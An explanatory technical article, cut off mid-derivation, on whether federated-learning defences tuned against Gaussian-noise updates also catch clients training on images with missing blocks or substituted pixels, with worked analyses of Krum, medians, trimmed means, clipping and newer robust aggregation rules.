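# Do federated learning defences tested on Gaussian noise hold against missing blocks and substituted pixels in training images?

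## What can be corrupted in federated image training?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Phones, hospitals or roadside cameras (the clients) each train a copy of the model on their own images and send a central server only the changes to the model's parameters. The server combines these changes and sends out the updated model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, 2016) introduced the name with phones in mind, because the photos and typed text on them are often too private or too bulky to collect.

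Only the client can see its images, so a device with a cracked lens or a hostile owner joins the training on the same terms as a sound one. Researchers have built defences that search the changes clients send for outliers, and many have tested them with Gaussian noise, which is random numbers drawn from the normal distribution. But cameras and storage can also lose a block of the picture or fill part of it with pixels that belong elsewhere. Whether a defence that catches the noise also catches this kind of damage depends first on what gets damaged and how much of it the server can observe.

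### One round of training

At the start of a round, the server picks some of the clients and sends them the current parameters. Each client trains on its own images for a set number of passes, running small batches through the model and adjusting the parameters after each batch to reduce the error. It then returns its update, which is the difference between its final parameters and those it received. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the old parameters and begins the next round. In *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks*, Eslami Abyane, Zhu and colleagues (2022) simulated 100 clients and picked ten at random in each round. Each chosen client made five passes over its images, and training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, took 1,000 rounds.

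The standard averaging rule, FedAvg or plain averaging, weights each client by the number of images it holds:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) uₖ

Here wₜ is the model's parameter vector before the round, uₖ is client k's update, nₖ is the number of images client k holds, and n is the total across all clients in the round. McMahan and colleagues average the clients' whole models instead of their updates, which gives the same result because the weights add up to one.

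This formula includes no check on quality. If ten clients hold the same number of images and one returns an update that is off by a vector e, the new model is off by e/10, however large e is.

Bad updates are hard to spot because honest updates also differ from one another, since clients hold different data. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, sort the differences in data into three kinds: clients may have different classes (hospitals that specialise in different diseases), different-looking images (phones in cities and in the countryside), or different amounts of data. They warn that these differences may make it hard for outlier-based methods to tell natural variation from an attack. The update from an honest clinic with an unusual scanner can differ more from the others than the update from a client whose images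 have missing blocks.

### Images, labels and updates

An attacker can alter the images or labels a client trains on (data poisoning) or the client's update itself (model poisoning). Faults can cause the same damage without malice. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, lists preprocessing bugs, noisy labels and unreliable clients alongside deliberate attacks.

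A client with damaged images still trains correctly on them, so the server receives a well-formed update. Because the images stay on the client, the server can only check whether the update differs from the others in size or direction. The same is true of wrong labels, which also stay on the client. If the update itself is altered, the server has the corrupted object but cannot know what the client would otherwise have sent.

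Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* that a server can inspect single updates only without secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals the round's combined result but hides each client's contribution. Under that protocol, the server cannot score clients individually, whichever of the three has been corrupted.

The Gaussian update attack is a form of model poisoning in which a client sends normally distributed random numbers in place of its update, or adds them to a real one. Eslami Abyane and colleagues used a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two. They point out that a client can strengthen this attack by raising the variance, whereas an attack that changes labels is limited by the number of labels in the data. Damaged images are also limited, because they can affect the server only through a normal training run.

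*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* argues that an effective defence against model poisoning by an attacker who can see the model would also stop data poisoning, because a client could send directly any update that training on bad data would produce. This reasoning holds for a defence that withstands every possible update, but not for one that has been tested only against random Gaussian numbers, which are just one kind of update and a conspicuous one.

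### Three ways to damage an image

Write xᵢⱼ for the value of an image at row i and column j, in one colour channel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1. Gaussian image noise adds an independent random number to every value:

x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ, with each εᵢⱼ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

Random block dropout needs a mask m that equals 1 inside a randomly placed rectangle and 0 outside it. The image goes to zero wherever the mask is 1:

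x′ᵢⱼ = (1 − mᵢⱼ) xᵢⱼ

Pixel substitution puts other values, zᵢⱼ, in the masked places:

x′ᵢⱼ = (1 − mᵢⱼ) xᵢⱼ + mᵢⱼ zᵢⱼ

The replacement values z may be random numbers or pixels from another image, and the mask may be a rectangle or scattered single pixels. Only the rectangular mask makes the corruption structured, meaning that it affects neighbouring pixels together.

Engineers use both masking operations in non-federated training to make a classifier rely on more of the picture. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, set the pixels in a randomly placed square to zero. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017) gives each pixel in a random rectangle its own random value from 0 to 255.

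A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 positions, and 3,072 values across its three colour channels. The 16 by 16 block that DeVries and Taylor chose for this dataset covers a quarter of the positions. Their procedure picks the centre of the square at random and lets the square extend past the edge, so by a short calculation it blanks about 19% of the image on average, and the full quarter in only 28% of cases. *Survey* (2021), a review of image mixing and deletion methods, notes that Random Erasing keeps its rectangle inside the image. Two experiments with "16 by 16 blocks" can therefore remove different amounts of the image.

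A block of pixels set to zero can be black or grey, depending on whether the zeros are written before or after normalisation. Before training, software usually normalises each colour channel by subtracting the channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, roughly the figures for CIFAR-10, a black pixel, stored as 0, becomes (0 − 0.5) / 0.25 = −2. A zero written after normalisation is the channel's average, a dull grey. DeVries and Taylor recommend centring the data on zero so that the blanked squares disturb the statistics of a training batch as little as possible. A dead sensor region or a truncated file is more likely to produce black.

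The table shows the expected squared change that each kind of damage makes to a normalised image, calculated from those figures and summed over all 3,072 values. The calculation assumes that a block lies wholly inside the image and covers pixels of average brightness and contrast. The last column gives the standard deviation of Gaussian noise that would produce the same total.

| Damage to one image | Values altered | Total squared change | Equivalent noise |
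|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1 | 3,072 | 3,072 | 1.00 |
| Block set to black | 768 | 3,840 | 1.12 |
| Block of uniformly random values | 768 | 1,792 | 0.76 |
| Block copied from another image | 768 | 1,536 | 0.71 |
| Block set to the channel mean | 768 | 768 | 0.50 |

The first row uses the noise level from *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026), which adds noise of standard deviation 1 to the normalised training images of 30% of its clients. In total, a black block changes an image slightly more than this noise does, and a grey block changes it much less.

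Even when the total change is equal, noise and missing blocks differ mainly in how that change is arranged. Noise nearly cancels when averaged over a 16 by 16 area, typically leaving a shift of one sixteenth of a unit, while a black block shifts the average of the same area by two units. Noise also leaves some information about the original in every pixel. When single pixels go missing, their neighbours carry much the same information, as DeVries and Taylor observe, but a missing block removes the neighbours too.

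Federated experiments have tended not to separate noise from occlusion. Eslami Abyane and colleagues use Gaussian noise to represent, among other things, images "occluded because of the problems with the camera", although occlusion hides part of an image rather than adding noise to it. Other experiments cover more types of corruption. *Robust Asymmetric Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Corrupted Clients* (2025) follows a well-known benchmark of common image corruptions by Hendrycks and colleagues. Li, Funk and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data*, include blur, fog, snow, contrast changes and JPEG compression.

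This last study also comes closest to testing missing blocks. It replaces training samples with black patches, patches of Gaussian noise or computer-generated pictures, and leaves the labels unchanged. However, each patch replaces the whole sample, and the main patch test replaced every image on 15 of the 20 clients. That is far more corruption than a minority of clients whose images are each missing a quarter. No published federated experiment appears to isolate random block dropout, so what follows about it rests largely on derivation and on similar cases like this one.

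Some similar names refer to changes to the model. In *FEDOBD* (2022), Chen, Chen and colleagues use "block dropout" to mean leaving out blocks of the network to reduce communication. The "Drop Attack" that Li, Zhou and colleagues describe in *GuardFed* (2025) sets model parameters to zero. In *Dropout Attacks* (2023), Yuan, Oprea and Tan manipulate which neurons a network switches off during training and leave the images intact.

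### What the label does

The same damaged picture can teach a model quite different things, depending on the label that goes with it.

In the mildest case, the image is corrupted but its label stays correct. A picture of a car with a block missing, still labelled "car", is a usable training example, though a harder one. Security researchers call such damage clean-label poisoning when it is deliberate. *FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) represents the corruption as replacing (x, y) with (x + Δx, y) for a share γ of the client's images. *The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data* (2025) confines the change to one class and raises the affected share from 10% to 90%.

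A model trained on wrong labels learns to associate images with the wrong classes. The mislabelled images may be damaged or intact. The "overlap" fault of Eslami Abyane and colleagues, for example, copies intact images from one common class and labels them as another. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues consider such dirty-label poisoning the easier type to detect, since the image and label visibly disagree. Spotting that disagreement requires looking at both, which a federated server cannot do.

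These two cases are less distinct than the terms suggest. If pixels from a dog picture replace a quarter of a cat picture, the label "cat" is still true, but if they replace the whole picture, the unchanged label becomes false. Similarly, in the fully replaced samples of Li and colleagues, a black square keeps its original label "ship", which no longer describes anything in the image.

The remaining case is a backdoor, a fixed pattern tied to a chosen label, such as a small "Z" in the corner of plane images that the attacker has labelled "car". Random block dropout differs because a block whose position is unrelated to the class carries no information about the label. But heterogeneous data can accidentally make a missing block predict the label, for example when a client photographs mostly one class with a camera that has a dead patch in a fixed place.

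### What "tuned to Gaussian noise" can mean

The phrase covers three different dependencies, and each can fail for its own reason.

A defence may have a threshold set on Gaussian noise. Suppose a server scores clients by their distance from the typical update, honest clients score between 1 and 2, and noisy ones score around 10. A cut-off of 5 then looks perfect, and a client with missing blocks that scores 3 walks through. Hallaji and colleagues illustrate how such a number comes about, though not for Gaussian noise alone: they flag scores more than λ standard deviations above the mean, and settled on λ = 2 from measured error rates. Error rates depend on the attacks in the test, so the threshold does too. (Their method also feeds random noise into the clients' models, but as a probe, to see how the models react.)

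Gaussian noise may also have been used to train or validate a detector, which scores clients and excludes or down-weights suspicious ones. *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (2020) tests its detector on clients that add Gaussian noise to their updates, as well as on sign-flipped updates and backdoors. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) reports on label flipping, sign flipping and added Gaussian noise. Both papers go beyond noise, but neither includes a structured image corruption. Success against these attacks therefore doesn't show whether the features that expose noise respond to a missing block at all.

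The third dependency is the assumption, in some defences, that the scores of honest clients follow a Gaussian curve. This is separate from the use of Gaussian noise as an attack. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) starts with rounds presumed free of attackers, measures how similar the clients' updates are, keeps the densest cluster, and fits a mean and variance to it. It then leaves later updates out of the average if they stray too far from this profile. The baseline is already in place when a malicious client joins later, but a camera that was faulty from the first day may have helped to form it, unless the clustering step happened to leave that client out.

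*FedLNS* (2026), a defence for language models, avoids the trusted phase. In every round it fits the clients' signatures with one Gaussian component and then with two, and chooses between the fits using a statistical criterion that penalises extra complexity. If it chooses two components, it keeps the group closer to a stored reference. Otherwise, it treats every client as honest. Applied to images, this rule would miss any damage too slight to split the clients into two visible groups, and honest but heterogeneous clients could form two groups without any corruption.

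## How do robust aggregation rules treat Gaussian noise and small consistent shifts?

The proofs for the best-known robust aggregation rules hold for any update a bad client sends, not only Gaussian noise, so they should also cover a client whose images have missing blocks. But they only guarantee that the combined update stays within a certain distance of the honest average, and that distance grows with the differences between honest clients. The rules work well against large Gaussian noise, which falls far outside the range of honest updates. Damaged images can instead shift a client's update slightly in the same direction every round, and that shift can stay within the range.

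### How the six rules combine updates

Plain averaging cannot tolerate a single bad client. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a client that knows what the others will send can choose its own update so that the average equals any vector it likes. ("Byzantine" is the computer scientists' word for a participant that may behave in any way at all.) Their alternative, Krum, throws away every update except one. If there are n clients and the server assumes that f of them are bad, it works as follows:

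1. Measure the squared distance between every two updates.
2. Score each client by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
3. Use the update with the lowest score as the result of the round.

With ten clients, two of them assumed bad, Krum scores each update by adding up its squared distances to the 6 nearest others. Suppose the eight honest updates all lie at a squared distance of 2 from one another, and each bad update lies at a squared distance of 100 from every other update. Each honest update has seven honest neighbours, so it scores 6 × 2 = 12, while each bad one scores 6 × 100 = 600. Krum picks the lowest score, so it returns one of the honest updates.

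The score leaves out the farthest updates because, if it covered all of them, one bad client could send an update remote enough to drag the centre of the whole group away, and a second could place its update at that centre and get the lowest score. Bad clients can still help each other by sending the same vector close to the honest updates. If two do this at a squared distance of 2.2 from the honest updates, each scores 0 + 5 × 2.2 = 11, which beats the honest score of 12.

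Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead of keeping one. Engineers often prefer it because it performs better, but no one had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. The original version tolerates fewer than (n − 2)/2 bad clients. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) raises this limit to just under half by changing how many distant updates the score leaves out.

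With the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' values for each model parameter separately and takes the middle one (with ten clients, the average of the fifth and sixth). With the trimmed mean, it sorts the values in the same way, drops the f largest and f smallest, and averages the rest (six values with ten clients and f = 2). Both rules can use different clients for different parameters, so the result need not resemble any single client's update.

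The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. No formula gives it directly, so servers usually approximate it with Weiszfeld's algorithm, which starts from a guess, weights each client's update by one divided by its distance from the guess, takes the weighted average as the new guess, and repeats. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, found that three to five repetitions give a good answer. Because each repetition is only a weighted average, the method can run under secure aggregation, but it requires each client to compute its own weight correctly. A phone with a cracked lens will still do this, though an attacker who controls the phone's software may not.

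Bulyan, which El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault published in 2018, combines Krum with a median. It runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the update Krum picks each time, until it has n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the n − 4f values closest to the median of those updates. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 clients, so tolerating two bad clients requires eleven in total. With eleven clients, it would select seven updates and average three values per parameter. Since the selection depends on Krum, attacks designed for Krum carry over to Bulyan, as *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) points out.

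Norm clipping excludes nobody. It limits the length of each update to a threshold τ and then averages:

u → u × min(1, τ / ‖u‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of the update, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Clipping shortens any update longer than τ to length τ without changing its direction, and leaves shorter updates unchanged. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, set τ to the median length of all updates received so far, then group the clipped updates by direction and average the largest group. A related method, centred clipping, limits each update's distance from a running estimate of the centre, which starts at the previous round's result.

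### What the guarantees assume

Theorists now compare most of these rules with a single number, the robustness coefficient κ, which comes from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023). Let x̄ be the average of the honest updates and V their average squared distance from x̄. A rule with result A has coefficient κ if, whatever the f bad clients send,

‖A − x̄‖² ≤ κ V

The table gives the known coefficients for ten clients, two of them bad, calculated from the formulas collected in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025).

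| Rule | Coefficient | With n = 10, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Krum (variant that leaves out f updates) | 6(n − f) / (n − 2f) | 8.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4((n − f) / (n − 2f))² | 7.1 |
| Geometric median | 4((n − f) / (n − 2f))² | 7.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f) / (n − 2f)² | 2.7 |
| Lowest value any rule can have | f / (n − 2f) | 0.33 |

These are upper limits on the error, and the true values may be smaller. Bareilles and colleagues have tightened the limit for Krum. Plain averaging has no finite coefficient.

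The inequality holds however the bad updates are distributed, provided bad clients are a minority, but it is only useful if V is small. The original theorem for Krum also requires honest clients to draw their data independently from the same source, and their average update to be long compared with the differences between their updates. For ten clients with two bad, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues requires the true gradient to be more than six times as long as the typical deviation of an honest update from it. Larger training batches reduce this deviation by averaging over more images, but a ratio of six is hard to achieve for a large network.

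The server must also choose f, the number of bad clients it allows for. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove that assuming too few can make the error arbitrarily large. Assuming too many is also harmful because it raises the lowest possible coefficient, from 0.33 to 1 if two of ten clients are bad and the server allows for four. An operator can perhaps guess how many attackers to expect, but has little basis for guessing how many cameras have failed.

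### Why large Gaussian noise stands out

Suppose every honest update is the same vector g plus independent random noise, with standard deviation s in each of d parameters. Subtracting one honest update from another cancels g and leaves a variance of 2s² in each parameter, so the squared distance between them is about 2s²d.

Now let an attacker send pure Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Nothing cancels, and its squared distance from an honest update is about

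(σ² + s²)d + ‖g‖²

If σ is ten times s, this is at least 101s²d, about fifty times the honest figure. In the example with ten clients, an honest client gets a Krum score of about 12s²d and an attacker gets at least 606s²d. With many parameters, the scores vary little relative to these averages, so the two groups do not overlap.

The other rules also limit such an attacker's influence. The geometric median gives it about a tenth of an honest client's weight, and clipping shortens its update to the length of the others. Each attacker's noise is also different, so it mostly cancels out when added together. If 20 attackers each add one unit of noise in a random direction, the total is about 4.5 units, compared with 20 if they all push in the same direction. In the coordinate-wise median, roughly half the noisy values fall on each side of the honest ones, so the median hardly moves.

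All this depends on σ being well above s. When the two are equal, an attacker's distance exceeds the honest one only by ‖g‖². When σ is half of s, the attacker can have the advantage, because faint noise lies closer to the centre of the group than a typical honest update does. By the same calculation, Krum will choose the attacker whenever g is shorter than the typical honest deviation, s√d. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires g to be six times longer. It also does little damage in a single round, because an update of faint random noise barely changes the model.

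### How far a consistent shift can hide

If a client trains honestly on damaged images and its update is an honest one plus a fixed vector b, its squared distance from another client's honest update averages 2s²d + ‖b‖². To detect b from this distance, the server must distinguish it from 2s²d, the average for two honest updates.

For a model with d = 1,000,000 parameters, the squared distance between two honest updates averages 2,000,000s², with a standard deviation of √(8d) s², or about 2,800s². A shift with ‖b‖ below about 50s adds less than one standard deviation, so it is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in a single distance. A Krum score combines six distances, but this lowers the limit only to about 40s because the client's own noise enters all six.

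For comparison, two honest updates are typically 1,400s apart. The shift hides because it adds only 0.1% to the squared distance.

The shift is large, however, along its own direction. Honest noise spreads over a million directions, with a standard deviation of s in each. A shift of 50s lies entirely in one direction, where it is fifty times the noise's standard deviation. A server that knew which direction to check would detect it immediately, but Krum and the geometric median use only distances and don't check individual directions.

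If two of ten clients have this shift, the plain average moves by 10s in the direction of b. The geometric median moves almost as far. A shifted client lies about 1,001s from the centre and an honest one about 1,000s, so the shifted client loses only 0.1% of its weight. Norm clipping makes just as little difference, because the shift barely changes the update's length. Krum picks one client's update. Its chance of picking a shifted one is nearly the usual two in ten, and if it does, the model receives the whole of b.

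All of this is consistent with the guarantees, which allow errors much larger than a drift of 10s. With eight honest clients, the updates are about 935s from their average. Krum's coefficient of 8 therefore allows an error of up to about 2,600s, and even the lowest possible coefficient allows 540s.

The figure of 50s assumes that the noise in each parameter is independent, which makes a shift easier for the server to detect. In a real network, many parameters move together. If the million parameters moved in 1,000 groups, with identical noise within each group, the honest squared distances would still average 2,000,000s², but their standard deviation would grow to about 89,000s². The server would then miss a shift of up to about 300s.

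Small consistent shifts are even harder to detect when clients' data are heterogeneous, because honest clients then have consistent shifts of their own, which may be just as large. Robust aggregation rules can also discard useful clients. Li, Ngai and Voigt trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, all honest, whose classes were very unevenly distributed. Plain averaging reached 63% accuracy, Krum 27% and the geometric median 28%.

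### Why the median does not remove small shifts

The coordinate-wise median doesn't use distances, so it might seem to escape this problem. Consider a single parameter and a large number of clients. The honest values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and 20% of clients have the same distribution moved up by some amount. The median is the value m that has half the clients below it. If Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point, and we measure both m and the shift b in units of s, then

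0.8 Φ(m) + 0.2 Φ(m − b) = 0.5

Solving this for several shifts, and calculating the trimmed mean with 20% removed at each end, gives the following errors.

| Shift of the 20% | Error of the mean | Error of the trimmed mean | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5s | 0.10s | 0.10s | 0.10s |
| 1s | 0.20s | 0.19s | 0.18s |
| 2s | 0.40s | 0.32s | 0.29s |
| 10s | 2.00s | 0.42s | 0.32s |

When a fifth of the values shift by 10s, the mean moves by 2s but the median moves by only 0.32s, and even an infinite shift would not move the median further. When they shift by 0.5s, the mean moves by 0.10s and the median by 0.098s, so the median removes only 2% of the error. After such a small shift, the shifted values are still mixed in with the honest ones, so they raise the median almost as much as the mean. Trimming fails for the same reason, since most of the extreme values it removes come from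 honest clients.

With normally distributed noise, the median also varies about 25% more from round to round than the mean does. So if the shift is 0.5s, a server that switches from the mean to the median gets almost the same bias and more noise.

A shift of 0.5s in all million parameters would have a length of 500s, and Krum would detect it if the noise were independent. The same shift in only 10,000 parameters has a length of 50s and would pass both kinds of rule almost unchanged. Bulyan, which applies one kind after the other, offers no extra protection here because its first stage accepts the client and its second stage uses a median.

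Experiments with deliberate attacks also show that small consistent changes are harder for these rules than noise. In one attack that Li, Ngai and Voigt tested, every bad client sends the honest average reversed and halved. With five bad clients out of 20, plain averaging still moves the model in the right direction, at about 63% of the normal speed. On CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed data, plain averaging, which has no defence, reached 76% accuracy. Three robust rules did worse, with the coordinate-wise median reaching 66%, Krum 55% and the geometric median 50%.

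Those figures probably exaggerate the danger from image damage. The attackers all send the same vector, and identical vectors make one another look less like outliers, as in the Krum example with a squared distance of 2.2. Two cameras with the same fault would produce similar shifts but different noise, so their updates would not be identical. The attack also points directly against the honest average, and there is no particular reason to expect a missing block to shift an update in that direction.

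### The Gaussian update attack as a test

Tests of robust aggregation rules against Gaussian noise go back to Krum. The first version of the Krum paper, by Blanchard and colleagues (March 2017), contained only proofs. The conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), added experiments in which a third of the workers sent vectors drawn from a high-variance Gaussian distribution. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta ran a similar test in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018), where they proposed the geometric and coordinate-wise medians for training neural networks. They used 20 workers and replaced the gradients of six with random vectors with mean 0 and standard deviation 200. Averaging failed, but all the other rules trained successfully, with gaps between them that Xie and colleagues call tiny. The geometric median behaved as if there were no attack.

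The rules that passed the Gaussian test included the medoid, which picks the update with the smallest total distance to all the others. The medoid has no protection against colluding attackers, and Xie and colleagues included it knowing that it did not meet their definition of robustness. The test could therefore distinguish averaging from the other rules, but not robust rules from fragile ones. Xie and colleagues list the Gaussian attack among the "weaker attacks" because the attacker needs no information about the other workers.

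Pillutla and colleagues, who brought the geometric median to federated learning, ran a test closer to camera damage. Some of their clients trained on photographic negatives of handwritten characters, with the correct labels. The geometric median helped a simple linear model, but for a convolutional network, the usual type for images, it performed about the same as plain averaging. In their other test, an attack reversed the weighted average. The geometric median kept training stable under this attack, while plain averaging usually diverged.

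By 2023 some studies used much fainter noise. Li, Ngai and Voigt added noise with a mean and a variance of 0.1 to the updates of five clients out of 20. The nonzero mean adds a small shift in the same direction to every parameter. With evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, accuracy under plain averaging dropped to 10%, which is random guessing, while Krum stayed at 72%, the same as without an attack. The noise was large enough to make the five clients easy to detect, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of a shift alone.

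The test is still in regular use. Kritharakis and colleagues included added Gaussian noise in their 2025 evaluation. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, have 10% or 30% of 50 clients send random vectors from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 90. Today's papers usually add other attacks, and the comparison shows how little the Gaussian one demands. With 30% of clients bad on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the geometric median reached 58% under Gaussian noise. When the bad clients instead sent the honest average reversed and shrunk to a tenth, training did not converge. Bulyan fell from 54% to 27% between the same two attacks. (Here too, the bad clients all sent identical vectors.)

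Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six attacks, including the Gaussian attack, in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*. On MNIST's handwritten digits, with six bad clients out of 20 and moderately heterogeneous data, all seven rules they compared scored between 94.5% and 96.6% against the Gaussian attack. On CIFAR-10, Krum scored about 52%, while most other rules reached around 70%. But Krum scored no better against most of the other attacks, so its score is probably low because it learns from only one client per round.

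### What the newer rules change

The truncated-quadratic rule of Wang and colleagues corrects a weakness of clipping. A clipped update still pulls the average with a force of up to τ, however absurd it is, and several bad clients pulling the same way produce a lasting error. Wang and colleagues show this in two dimensions, with ten honest points around (0, 0) and nine bad ones around (10, 10). Centred clipping, which they prove equivalent to a classical method called the Huber loss, ends up away from the honest centre even when it starts there. Their rule removes the pull entirely:

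1. Start from an estimate v of the centre.
2. Ignore every client farther than τ from v.
3. Move v by the sum of the remaining clients' differences from it, divided by n.
4. Recalculate τ and repeat (ten times in the experiments).

This procedure is named after the penalty it minimises, which grows with the square of a client's distance up to τ and stays constant beyond it. Moving an outlier farther away therefore changes nothing.

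The threshold depends on the share δ of bad clients and on the honest spread:

τ² = ((1 − δ) / δ) × (‖v − x̄‖² + V)

Both x̄ and V are unknown, so the server estimates x̄ with the coordinate-wise median and V from each parameter's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the clients' values from their median. Extreme updates have little effect on either estimate. Neither assumes Gaussian attackers, and the server does not have to tune a threshold on noisy clients in advance.

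The rule still accepts small shifts because it is designed to keep anything that resembles normal variation. In the example with a million parameters and 20% bad clients, the formula puts τ at about 1,350s once v is near the centre, while an honest client lies at 1,000s. The rule counts a client in full until its shift exceeds roughly 900s, and then ignores it.

Zuo and colleagues make distance-based rules faster by using a random projection to compress every update to 4,096 numbers, which approximately preserves distances. For Krum on CIFAR-10, this cut the server's computation time from about 8 seconds to 0.07 seconds, with similar accuracy. However, the projection adds a random error of about 2% to each squared distance, which in the same example raises the size of shift that can go undetected from about 50s to about 210s. The method does not work for the coordinate-wise median or the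 trimmed mean, because the projection mixes all the parameters together.

Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, itself included, before the server applies a rule such as Krum. Chen, Zhang and Huang use it to bring Krum's coefficient to within a constant factor of the best possible. According to a condition that Wang and colleagues cite, mixing improves a rule with a coefficient of 8 only when fewer than 10% of clients are bad. Mixing also averages a well-hidden shift into its neighbours' updates instead of removing it.

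The results of Wang and colleagues are consistent with this. One of their attacks sends a multiple of the average honest update. They enlarged it until it was longer than the honest updates, because the usual small version "is not an outlier". With six bad clients out of 20 on MNIST, their truncated-quadratic rule reached 96% accuracy against the enlarged attack, compared with 87% for the coordinate-wise median and 80% for the Huber method. The Huber method did better against an attack that moves each parameter by only a fraction of the spread of the honest updates. With seven bad clients, it reached 94.3%, compared with 91.5% for the truncated-quadratic rule.

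## How do noise, missing blocks and substituted pixels change a client's update?

Robust aggregation can fail to filter out a small, consistent shift in a client's update, so it matters how damaged images shift the update. In a linear model trained with squared error, where the shift can be calculated exactly, Gaussian noise shrinks the weights, while scattered missing pixels can enlarge them. A block that removes a whole group of related pixels at once may leave the weights unchanged.

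A linear model predicts a label y, here a number, by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. Write x for the pixels, w for the weights and w·x for the prediction. If the error on one image is ½(w·x − y)², its gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, is (w·x − y)x. The average over a client's images is

gradient = Sw − c

Each entry Sᵢⱼ of the matrix S is the average product of pixels i and j, and cᵢ is the average product of pixel i and the label. The client moves its weights a small step against the gradient, so a positive gradient lowers a weight.

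Suppose that pixels and labels both average zero, and that the server sends out the best model for clean data, where Sw = c. An honest client's update is then zero on average, so any nonzero average update from a corrupted client comes from the damage.

### Noise as a penalty on large weights

Gaussian image noise is unrelated to the image and the label, so it cancels out of every average product except that of a pixel with itself. That product grows by the noise variance σ²:

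gradient = (S + σ²I)w − c

I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At the clean optimum this leaves σ²w, which pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty of ½σ²‖w‖² to the error on clean images, would have exactly the same effect.

*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) proved a more general version that covers neural networks. If the noise is small and independent from pixel to pixel, training on noisy inputs leads to the same model as training on clean inputs with a penalty on how steeply the output changes with each input. In a linear model, those slopes are the weights. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) extends this interpretation to deep networks.

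Federated tests do not always meet the conditions of the proof. One of the federated experiments described earlier used noise with a standard deviation of 1 on normalised images, which is as large as the spread of the pixel values. The proof also drops a term involving second derivatives because it vanishes at the optimum. In the early rounds of training, the model is far from the optimum, so the term remains.

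Noise affects classifiers differently because they usually train on a different error function. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) found that for logistic regression, the standard linear method for two classes, the noise penalty includes a factor of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This factor is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so the same noise may change a client's update less as the model grows more confident during training. The formula is an approximation and tends to understate the penalty for very confident predictions.

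### Missing pixels

Let q be the chance that a client loses any given pixel, meaning that the pixel becomes zero, and let Rᵢⱼ be the chance that pixels i and j both survive. The average product of the two pixels falls to RᵢⱼSᵢⱼ, and the average product of a pixel and the label falls to (1 − q)cᵢ. The gradient becomes

gradient = (R∘S)w − (1 − q)c

where ∘ means multiplying the two matrices entry by entry. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, use the same survival probabilities to analyse cutout, the deliberate blanking of a block during training.

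At the clean optimum, cᵢ equals the sum of Sᵢⱼwⱼ over all pixels j. Substituting this gives pixel i a gradient equal to the sum of (Rᵢⱼ − (1 − q))Sᵢⱼwⱼ. Pixel i survives with probability 1 − q, either together with pixel j or without it, so the bracket is minus the probability that i survives and j does not:

gradientᵢ = − Σⱼ P(i kept, j lost) Sᵢⱼ wⱼ

A pair of pixels adds nothing to this sum if the two are uncorrelated, or if the damage always keeps or removes both. When the damage removes only one pixel of a correlated pair, the prediction loses that pixel's contribution, and training adjusts the surviving pixel's weight to compensate.

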